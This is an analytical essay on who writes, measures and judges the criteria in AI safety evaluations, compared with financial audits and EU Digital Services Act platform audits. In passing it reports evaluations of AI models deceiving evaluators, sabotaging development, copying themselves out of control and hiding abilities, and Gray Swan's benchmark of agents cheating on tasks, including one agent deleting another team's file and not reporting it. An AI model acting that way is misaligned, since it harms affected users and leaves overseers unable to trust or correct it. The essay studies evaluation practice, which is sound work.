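METR's second role is to evaluate models and review developers' safety work. When it tests a model, it often controls the whole process. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

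In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and about 25 minutes at 80%. Both estimates are for the same model on the same tasks. METR chose the tasks, the people it timed on them, and the reliability levels.

METR then used its measurements to assess whether GPT-5 might cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, by copying itself and surviving outside human control, or by deceiving evaluators and sabotaging AI development. It judged all three unlikely, relying partly on information from OpenAI. A tenfold speed-up is a reasonable threshold for concern, but a fivefold one may be too, and no law or standard-setter had chosen between them. METR defined the danger itself, as well as measuring the model and judging the results.

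METR does a different job when it reviews a developer's risk report. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would engage in sabotage, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had defined the risk, collected most of the evidence and reached the first verdict. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the overall conclusion, though it had reservations about some of the reasoning. METR had to judge whether the evidence was good enough, and again it had to decide for itself what counted as good enough.

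METR had encouraged developers to write safety policies, but it hadn't set Anthropic's thresholds or written the report under review, so it would be too simple to say that METR was checking work it had assigned. It is harder to say whether its earlier part in shaping the policies counts as a threat to its independence.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its own safety tests in December 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run each new model on them and publish every result. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks (reward hacking).

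The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. The final score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

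OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another plausible definition of cheating is unlikely to close the gap between the lowest and highest rates, but it could easily change the order of models whose rates are closer together.

Two evaluators could agree on everything an agent did and still record different results if they define reward hacking differently. In one of Gray Swan's examples, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan treats this as reward hacking. An evaluator with a narrower definition, who counted only attempts to fool the scoring system, might call it carelessness.

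Averaging the scenarios is also a choice. An agent that deletes other people's files every time in one scenario and behaves perfectly in the other 24 scores 4%. An agent that takes a trivial shortcut in 4% of its runs across all 25 gets the same score. A company with many shared servers would much prefer the second agent, but it couldn't tell them apart by the headline score.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a good reason, which is to stop developers from training models on them. But this means outsiders have to take Gray Swan's word for what is in the scenarios or rely on the examples it releases.

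The tracker's front page labels the cheating score "lower is better" and gives no pass mark. So Gray Swan decides what counts as cheating and whether it has occurred, but leaves readers to decide how much is acceptable. Readers may also draw conclusions beyond what was tested. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported a warning that a model that cheats would be worse when the stakes are higher. That may well be true, but a test of ordinary tasks can't establish it.

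InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Gray Swan's tracker as partly an attempt to help developers set common safety standards. If developers adopted Gray Swan's definition of cheating, one company's research decision would become the industry's criterion.

### The European Union's code of practice

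The European Union tells developers more than Illinois does about how to evaluate their models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm, and presumes that a model has it if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and others. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

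That chapter covers much of what Illinois leaves open. Developers must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Their methods must be at least state of the art. Their efforts to draw out a model's abilities should match what realistic attackers could manage, and they must reduce the chance that the model hides those abilities from testers. An evaluator who tried each question once, without tools, would have trouble defending the result under this code.

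Developers who sign also agree to let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one with an established safety record, or if they searched early and properly but found no one suitable.

Developers still set the thresholds, however. For each risk, a developer defines "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The developer also explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. One company could set its next tier for biological weapons at the point where a novice could make a known pathogen, and another at the point where an expert could make a new one. Each would have to justify its choice, but the code doesn't specify which is right. Developers can also use other acceptance criteria under the code if tiers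 don't suit a particular risk.

A European regulator can at least challenge a developer's choice of threshold. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and their reports on each model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines. Officials could reject a threshold because the reasons for it are poor, but they would be in a weaker position than the chair wholesaler's auditor because they would have no rule like IAS 2 to cite.

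The EU and Illinois use precise numbers to define which companies and models their rules cover, since revenue and computing operations are fairly easy to count. Neither has set a number for how much help with a weapon a model may give before it needs more protection.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has asked for outside assessments without saying much about how to do them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

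- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
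- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsider.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover different jobs. An auditor might read the company's records to see whether its monitoring software was switched on, while an evaluator might try to get a model past it. A company could presumably satisfy the accord with either.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argued that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might even assess controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her description of the gap is accurate. The Illinois rules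 on shareholdings and contingent fees look quite demanding compared with the accord.

The meaning of "working" is just as unsettled. If a monitor catches nine out of ten attempts to break into another computer, one assessor might pass it and another might fail it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may end up defining "working" for their own controls.

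The timetable makes the problem worse. In December the White House published deadlines that the companies had accepted (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor can't easily check that the criteria are suitable before taking the job if the client has another month to write them.

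The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms in much the same way. The government has a separate framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models, but it decided not to release it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Officials may find the framework useful for their own decisions, but nobody else can use it to judge a model or the quality of the officials' tests.

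### Who writes, measures and judges

The table separates who writes the criteria from who applies them. "Judges" means "decides whether the result is acceptable or whether someone has complied."

| Case | Who writes the criteria | Who measures | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The state defines catastrophic risk and the framework's topics; the developer sets the thresholds | The developer tests its models; the auditor examines its compliance | The developer decides whether a model passes; the auditor decides whether the developer complied |
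| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | METR | METR, with some information from OpenAI | METR |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic defines the risk; METR decides what evidence is good enough | Anthropic | Anthropic first, then METR |
| Gray Swan's cheating benchmark | Gray Swan, without a pass mark | Gray Swan | Gray Swan decides what was cheating; readers decide how much is acceptable |
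| EU code of practice | The code sets the risks and the quality of testing; the developer sets the thresholds | The developer and, in many cases, outside evaluators | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| White House accord | The companies, which are to develop standards together | The companies' internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator | The outsider, who reports to a committee of the company's board |

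## What did auditors do when an EU law gave them no agreed criteria?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties under it. Article 37 requires them to pay an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with their other duties.

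Many of the duties use everyday words and set no numbers. A platform must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and write its terms in "plain" language. When the first audits began, nobody had agreed what these words required, but the auditors had to give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two assurance levels, on each duty.

The rules on independence were much clearer. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, take a fee that depends on the result, or serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The ban on other services includes advice on internal controls, so it helps keep auditors from reviewing their own work as well as limiting their financial ties to the platform.

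### The platform's own benchmarks

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor defines the audit criteria on the basis of that information. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods, tests or samples. It is as if the chair wholesaler's auditor could count any shelf in the warehouse, but had to start from the wholesaler's own rule for valuing the chairs. (Illinois's SB 315 also leaves the thresholds to the audited company.)

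Suppose a platform allows itself 30 days to answer complaints and always answers within 29, but its auditor thinks 30 days is far too slow. According to the regulation's recitals, when a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

Zornetta reports that major audit firms told the Commission that leaving the criteria to auditors would make platforms harder to compare and might undermine the auditors' independence. Mazars, an accounting firm, asked for harmonised benchmarks. CCP, an academic research centre, objected that under the draft rules auditors would set the materiality thresholds that decided the outcome. The Commission did not write benchmarks, so the platforms had to write them.

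Deloitte, which later audited four of the services, briefed clients on what had changed in the final rules. It wrote that the Commission had removed "any suggestion that the auditor can or should substitute its own criteria" for management's, as numerous audit firms and platforms had recommended. Deloitte added that a platform and its auditor could discuss what kind of remark the auditor might make about a benchmark, and when. Such discussions could conflict with the ban on influencing the auditor's conclusions.

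### EY's audit of Facebook

The first audit reports, on 19 platforms and search engines, came out at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025). Holznagel read most of the reports and used EY's audit of Facebook as one of his main examples in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

Under "audit criteria", EY copied out the text of the law, although Holznagel had expected it to explain what it thought each duty required. If Facebook's owner, Meta, had defined a term, EY added the definition and labelled it as management's. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place where EY interpreted the law in substance or told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

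The reports did at least show the definitions. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content at seven infringements in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block limited by location. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient. Meta had not defined "without undue delay" for notices from trusted flaggers, the approved organisations that report illegal content.

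EY used the 72-hour limit because Meta had chosen it. The limit may be reasonable, but EY did not explain in the audit why 48 or 96 hours would have been wrong.

Holznagel thinks this approach also made EY miss problems. The DSA requires large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such an option but didn't keep it on after users chose it, and EY didn't mention this. An auditor with only the text of the law to go on can confirm that the option exists without asking whether the law requires it to stay on.

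### One duty, several definitions

Platforms must also make the controls for their recommendations "directly and easily accessible". In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) collected the platforms' definitions of this phrase. Facebook's definition required intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points, while Snap's required only that the tools be available to all users. Under Pinterest's definition, the option first appeared as a pop-up and was accessible in one click. EY audited all three companies and judged the same phrase by three definitions in the same year, so a control that passed at Snap could have failed at Pinterest.

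The tests varied too. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on duties that involve algorithms. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not establish that the settings worked properly throughout the period |
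| Show no profiling-based adverts to users known with "reasonable certainty" to be minors | EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | EY accepted the age that users state | KPMG gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
| Do not target adverts using sensitive personal data | Advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Advertisers are contractually responsible for the data they use | KPMG tested that the system blocks adverts containing forbidden keywords |

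Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" made the second duty much easier to audit. A 13-year-old who claims to be 25 counts as an adult under that definition, so EY did not need to examine how well Meta could guess a user's real age.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube and Meta got positive conclusions on claims that were no better supported. If this happens generally, companies benefit from having less candid auditors. But four reports are too few to show that it does, and Solarova and colleagues could see only what the auditors published, since the detailed technical annexes are confidential.

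### FTI's audit of X

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, a consultancy outside the big accounting firms, which worked on the audit from March to August 2024 (FTI Consulting, 2024). To check whether X's terms were in clear language, FTI applied specific readability tests and disclosed the benchmark, which Holznagel notes with approval.

FTI also judged duties that the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, and EY gave none on 14 of Facebook's duties. The duties FTI judged included those to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate, and Albert found that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on them.

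FTI complained that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected the risks, and that X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X counted this only as a protection, but FTI expected it to consider the harm from leaving the posts up as well.

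Zornetta counted nine failures in FTI's audit of X and none in EY's audit of Facebook. X may have complied less than Facebook, as Holznagel acknowledges, so the difference may not come from FTI's method. The large firms also weren't always lenient. Deloitte recorded 17 failures at Booking.com, while Holistic AI, a small specialist, recorded none at Wikipedia.

FTI's audit had weaknesses of its own. Chapman notes that FTI lacked the resources to carry out the testing it had planned on X's recommendations. FTI also concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires, but the European Commission (2026) has since ruled that X did not.

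Deloitte's audits show that an auditor using the client's own criteria can find incorrect figures without having to interpret vague terms. At Zalando, a fashion retailer, Deloitte applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its public transparency report. At Booking.com, it found errors in the published number of government orders about illegal products.

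### The second round

The second round of reports appeared in late 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% of the total, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The figures come from KPMG, one of the auditors. Platforms may well have improved, but easier benchmarks would have produced the same trend, and the second round also included platforms that were not in the first.

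The tallies of negative conclusions are also hard to reconcile. According to Compact, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained some, but Zornetta's table lists none for Facebook, YouTube and several others. So small differences in these counts between platforms or years probably mean little.

Of the original 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X had refused to carry out the recommendations of its auditor, FTI, on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold opinions. This is an inference from the sequence of events and BDO's membership, but BDO did withhold opinions.

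BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten parts of the law that were under investigation, including the risk duties that FTI had said X was breaching. BDO would otherwise have given X an overall opinion of "positive with comments", so it recorded no failures among the duties it judged. Comparing FTI and BDO, which audited X in successive years, is fairer than comparing EY at Facebook with FTI at X. The comparison is still imperfect because X could have fixed some of the problems between the two audits, and others fell under the parts of the law that BDO didn't judge.

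Like EY's, BDO's criteria combined the legal text with the client's definitions, some of which were very generous. Under Article 14(4), a platform must enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' rights. The definition in the report is "Performed in accordance with X's policies". X could meet that definition by following its policies carefully, even if the policies themselves were arbitrary. BDO made inquiries, inspected the published policies and gave a positive conclusion.

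For the duty to write clear terms, FTI had used readability tests, but BDO describes only making inquiries and inspecting the terms. BDO again reached a positive conclusion, though it wrote in the accompanying sentence that X "partially complied", which may be a drafting error. BDO did warn readers that choosing different but acceptable benchmarks could give materially different results.

### Why the auditors deferred

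BDO and most of the first-round auditors worked under ISAE 3000. The standard required the firms to follow professional ethics rules and to refuse work without suitable criteria, but they accepted the audits anyway.

The audit firms' best defence is the Commission's own regulation, which directs them to base the criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this can only mean using compatible measurements, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. The recital on "positive with comments" favours the firms. But the same regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures against systemic risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which they can't do just by repeating the platform's benchmarks, so the firms had more discretion than they used.

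The auditors also regarded legal interpretation as someone else's job. An accountant who decides what "frequently" means in a statute is doing a lawyer's work, and a court may later disagree. The firms refused to judge duties under investigation, saying that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. BDO added that it lacked enough documentation of the criteria behind the proceedings. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these omissions and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Meta.

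Holznagel would prefer auditors to publish their own interpretations and disagree openly, as lower courts do, until a consensus forms. He is right that copying out the law doesn't avoid interpretation, because an auditor who accepts 72 hours has accepted Meta's interpretation. But while the auditors disagreed, a platform could choose the one with the most lenient reading.

ISAE 3000's tests of suitability help explain why the arrangement looked respectable. Law is one source of established criteria, so the firms could start from the text of the DSA. The text alone isn't very reliable, since two auditors could easily disagree about what "timely" means. Adding Meta's 72-hour deadline solves that problem, because almost anyone with the records can check whether Meta met it. But it also makes the criteria less neutral, since Meta chose the deadline EY would judge it against.

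Article 37's independence rules don't deal with this exchange. An auditor with no shares in Meta, no consulting work and a fixed fee could still have passed Facebook using Meta's definitions. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, since many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Zornetta. The audits can't show how much, because a firm that wanted to keep its client, one that feared a lawsuit and one that was just following the regulation could all have written the same report.

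### Platforms and AI models

AI evaluators would face some of the same temptations as platform auditors, but the DSA's vague terms are part of a binding law, and a regulator can gradually clarify them. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users their age is no longer enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but Compact expects them to influence the third round of audits, and a platform that still relies on stated age may have to explain why. Nobody has yet issued similar guidance on how much help with a biological weapon is too much for an AI model to give.

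Agreeing on a threshold also settles less in an AI evaluation than in EY's audit. Once EY accepts 72 hours as the limit, its own choices should hardly affect whether Meta met it. An evaluator who accepts a developer's threshold still has to decide how to test for it, which could change the verdict. Evaluators who run their own tests are less likely than EY to adopt a client's method, but their own choices have more influence on the result.

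Platform auditors have to disclose more than AI evaluators do. The Commission requires them to set out their criteria for each duty and attach their contract with the platform, so Holznagel could trace EY's approach to its agreement with Meta. Most of the AI evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined disclosed nothing about the evaluators' contracts.

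## Can bias still be judged when the evaluator writes the criteria?

The accountants' method can still show that an evaluator has a reason to be biased, whoever wrote the criteria. It is harder to show that the bias changed the verdict, especially for models on which reasonable tests give different answers, because the verdict then depends on which test the evaluator picked.

### The five threats and the choice of test

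Suppose a developer hires a small firm to find out whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The firm chooses the questions, the number of attempts, and the score at which it would call the model dangerous.

The fee is as easy to see as it would be in an audit. Under the Code, as the ACCA publishes it, a fee that the client negotiates and pays creates a self-interest threat, which is more serious if that client provides a large share of the firm's income. An auditor could please the chair wholesaler only by overvaluing the stock or skipping part of the count, and a second auditor could discover this by repeating the work. The evaluator could please the developer by giving the model one attempt at each question instead of ten. That is a reasonable way to test a model, so anyone who repeated the work would get much the same score and find nothing wrong.

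Personal ties can have a similar effect. Under the Code, a familiarity threat may come from long association with the client's managers or with the subject matter. An evaluator who used to work for the developer, or who has tested its last six models, may come to see the developer's usual set-up as normal. An auditor with that kind of history might take a manager's word that the chairs are undamaged, whereas the evaluator might take the developer's word about what a realistic attacker would do and then measure the model accurately against it.

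A developer can intimidate an evaluator more easily when the evaluator wrote the criteria. A wholesaler that objects to a write-down has to show that IAS 2 doesn't require it, but a developer that objects to a bad result can dispute the criteria themselves. It can complain that no novice would try ten times, or that a threshold of 40% is arbitrary, and it will sometimes be right. An evaluator who gives way may have changed their mind for good reasons, or may just want to test the next model, and may not be sure which. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) warns that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable results. Refusing fees doesn't remove the problem, because the evaluator still needs access to the models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could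 revoke any authority METR has over it.

Advocacy also changes, though less obviously. The wholesaler's auditor has no particular reason to promote IAS 2, but an evaluator who invented a test would like others to adopt it and may defend it when it needs fixing. If a developer then writes the test into its safety framework, the evaluator can hardly defend the test without also defending the developer.

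### Is writing criteria a form of self-review?

Part 4B of the Code covers independence in assurance work other than audits and reviews of accounts. It doesn't mention developing criteria for a client. The closest passage gives examples of how a self-review threat might arise in an attestation engagement, such as when a practitioner prepares a forecast, values an asset or designs an IT system and then gives assurance on the result. In each example the practitioner helped to produce the information they later check, which someone who only wrote the criteria has not done.

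IESBA probably didn't mean to leave criteria out. In the same section, it acknowledges that nobody could list every service a firm might offer, and it tells firms to apply the general method to anything not listed.

The general definition of self-review fits fairly well. Suppose the evaluation firm sets the threshold at 50% in March, and in June it clears a model that scored 48%. In July a colleague finds that models scoring 45% can guide a novice through the work. Acting on this would mean admitting that the firm set the threshold too high and cleared a dangerous model, so the firm has a reason not to look very hard at the colleague's evidence.

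Another rule in Part 4B may be stricter. It forbids a firm from taking on a management responsibility related to the thing it gives assurance on, and examples of such responsibilities include setting policies. An evaluator that set a developer's threshold would come close to breaking this rule. A firm may give advice, as long as the client's own managers make the decision and someone with suitable skills oversees the work. But if a developer adopts whatever number its evaluator suggests, advising differs little from deciding. METR's part in shaping developers' safety policies looks like a milder case, because METR left the thresholds to the developers.

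Firms usually deal with self-review by giving the two jobs to different people. That is awkward in AI evaluation because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, developing a test, running it and interpreting the result tend to blur together. Finding the prompts that bring out a model's abilities can take many rounds of work on that model, and interpreting a score accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed.

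### The case that the framework still works

The IAASB expected practitioners to encounter purpose-made criteria. Paragraph A56 of ISAE 3000 lists what they should consider before accepting a job, including who selected the criteria and how much judgement and "scope for bias" there is in applying them. The IAASB adds that purpose-made criteria are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, and that the client or the intended users should preferably acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. A practitioner who discovers partway through the job that the criteria are biasing the results in a material and pervasive way should issue an adverse conclusion.

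The Code also doesn't require anyone to prove bias. An auditor who owns shares in the wholesaler has to sell them even if every figure in the accounts is correct. An outsider can apply the same rule to an evaluator with shares in a developer without knowing the right verdict on the model.

Outsiders can examine the evaluator's reasons as well as the verdict. Under ISAE 3000, they can evaluate a professional judgement by asking whether it competently applies the relevant principles and fits the facts known at the time. The practitioner must keep records that would let an experienced colleague understand the significant judgements. An evaluator who gave the model only one attempt and recorded a poor reason for doing so would do badly under such a review.

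The Code already deals with subjective work in its rules on valuations for audit clients. A firm may not provide a valuation to an audit client if it involves significant subjectivity and will materially affect the accounts. For listed companies and other public interest entities, the Code forbids any valuation that might create a self-review threat. IESBA explains that a valuation is unlikely to be significantly subjective when law or generally accepted standards settle the assumptions or methods, because two or more parties would then probably get similar results. Under the Code's new rules on outside experts, one factor in judging threats is similarly whether the work would come out materially different if someone else did it.

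IESBA wrote the valuation rule for financial audits, and it doesn't apply directly to a test of an AI model. But the question behind it is worth asking about an evaluator's criteria.

### The case that it fails

People usually detect a biased auditor by comparing the auditor's verdict with the one the criteria support. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement relies on the same comparison. An outsider who suspects the wholesaler's auditor can value the chairs again. If the outsider suspects the AI evaluator instead, they can repeat the test, get 48%, and confirm that it is below the evaluator's threshold of 50%. The outsider might have preferred a threshold of 40%, but the evaluator can reply that 50% is also reasonable, and the evaluator may be right.

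The self-review threat has the same weakness, because failing to question an earlier judgement matters most when questioning it would reveal a mistake. In the threshold example, a colleague found evidence that 50% was too high. Often there will be no such evidence, because nobody can check the threshold against real attacks. Then the colleague could only say that they would have picked 40%. A reviewer from another firm could check the arithmetic and the records, but would have little basis for overruling the choice.

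In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says of her work with clients that "a hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good". She thinks being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible at present. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that when every firm invents its own tests, it is hard to compare their numbers "and keep independence". Both mostly discuss testing AI products for the businesses that use them. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have even less evidence on which to base criteria, since few of them can watch the harm occur.

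In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that outside evaluators could do valuable work on the risk of humans losing control of AI, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report their models' results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

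This argument goes a bit too far, because people have caught biased researchers without agreed criteria. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The researchers had no clear theory of what would count as language, and often decided by whether individual signs looked impressive. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and the tapes showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Terrace could see that this was a mistake without having a definition of language.

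But Terrace caught a mistake that hardly anyone would defend once they had seen it. A choice such as giving a model one attempt instead of ten can be defended. Good records can expose an evaluator who does something indefensible, but they help much less when an evaluator chooses between two defensible options for bad reasons.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator tests whether a model can answer questions about growing a virus, and clears the model if it scores below a threshold. Competent people would accept any of three methods and any of three thresholds. All three methods let the model use tools, but they differ in how many attempts it gets and whether the evaluator gives it extra training first.

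| Method | Score | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38 | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Ten attempts | 52 | Don't clear | Don't clear | Clear |
| Ten attempts after extra training | 61 | Don't clear | Don't clear | Don't clear |

Four of the nine combinations clear the model. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer could allow one attempt and say that most novices give up quickly. An evaluator who wanted to cause alarm could allow ten attempts, set the threshold at 50, and say that terrorists are patient. Every number in both reports would be accurate, and both reasons would be sensible. A reader with only one of the reports couldn't tell whether the evaluator had chosen the criteria for the stated reason or to reach the verdict.

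Agreeing on a threshold wouldn't solve this, because at each of the three thresholds the model passes under at least one method and fails under at least one other. Agreeing on a method would help more with these particular numbers, because the model passes at every threshold with one attempt and fails at every threshold with extra training. With ten attempts and no extra training, the result still depends on the threshold.

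Bias is also hard to detect from an evaluator's track record. Suppose the evaluator tests ten models, all with the scores in the table, and clears all ten. If it had picked one of the nine combinations at random each time, the chance of this would be (4/9)¹⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. But honest evaluators don't pick at random. One that always allows a single attempt, because it sincerely believes novices give up quickly, would also clear all ten. It would be more suspicious if the evaluator kept changing methods and every method it used cleared the client, but even this could have an honest explanation, since different models sometimes need different tests.

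A second model scores 12, 18 and 25 with the same three methods, and all nine combinations clear it. If the evaluator owns shares in the developer, the shares are still a threat under the Code, and the evaluator should sell them. But as long as the evaluator reported the scores honestly, the shares made no difference to the verdict, because an evaluator without shares would also have cleared the model. An evaluator who refused to clear it would need a threshold of 25 or less, or a much more demanding method, and would have to explain why nobody else had thought that necessary.

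The nine combinations are a small example of a range of defensible criteria, meaning all the combinations of method and threshold that competent, unbiased evaluators would accept for a given question. When every combination in the range leads to the same verdict, an outsider can compare the evaluator's verdict with it, almost as if there were a standard, and the accountants' framework remains mostly usable. When the combinations lead to different verdicts, the framework can still identify an evaluator with a motive for bias, but usually can't show whether that motive decided the result.

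Accountants have this problem on a smaller scale. IAS 2 allowed the wholesaler to value its chairs at either £120,000 or £128,000. If the bank requires at least £110,000 of stock, the wholesaler gets its loan under both formulas. If the bank requires £125,000, the wholesaler gets the loan only at the higher valuation, and an auditor who accepted that figure to help a friend would be hard to catch. But IAS 2 limits the difference to £8,000 in this case, so the choice of formula could affect fewer loans, whereas no comparable rule limits an AI evaluator's choices.

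### Who decides what is defensible?

The obvious objection is that whoever decides which criteria belong in the range may also be biased. The developer of the first model might say that extra training is unrealistic because its customers can't retrain the model. Without that method, four of the six remaining combinations clear the model. A cautious evaluator might say that a single attempt doesn't test what a determined attacker could do. If we drop that method instead, only one of the six remaining combinations clears the model. Both arguments have some merit. Defining the range as whatever "unbiased" evaluators would accept doesn't help much if we can't tell who is unbiased.

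Whoever controls the range could even produce a unanimous verdict on the first model. If a developer persuaded everyone that one attempt was the only proper method, it could truthfully announce that the model had passed at every defensible threshold. So a unanimous verdict is trustworthy only if the range includes the methods and thresholds that the evaluator's critics would have chosen.

The objection is serious, but it matters more for some models than for others. The second model is cleared under all nine combinations, so excluding some of them would not change its result. Its highest score is 15 points below the lowest threshold, so only a far stricter threshold or method would. People can therefore agree about this model even if they disagree about exactly where the range ends. For the first model, they would have to settle the argument about methods before the verdict meant very much.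 The standard in the EU's code of practice, that developers should match the efforts of realistic attackers, might narrow that argument, but people also disagree about which attackers are realistic.

Split verdicts will also become more common for a while because models are becoming more capable. OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in one model, and an evaluator working on a model like that is probably closer to the first example than the second.

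### Evaluators with strong beliefs

The pressures described in the Code mostly push an auditor towards the client. An AI evaluator can also be biased against the developer if they already believe AI is very dangerous. In the invented example, this evaluator would tend to favour extra training and a threshold of 40, and might sincerely regard anything less as negligent.

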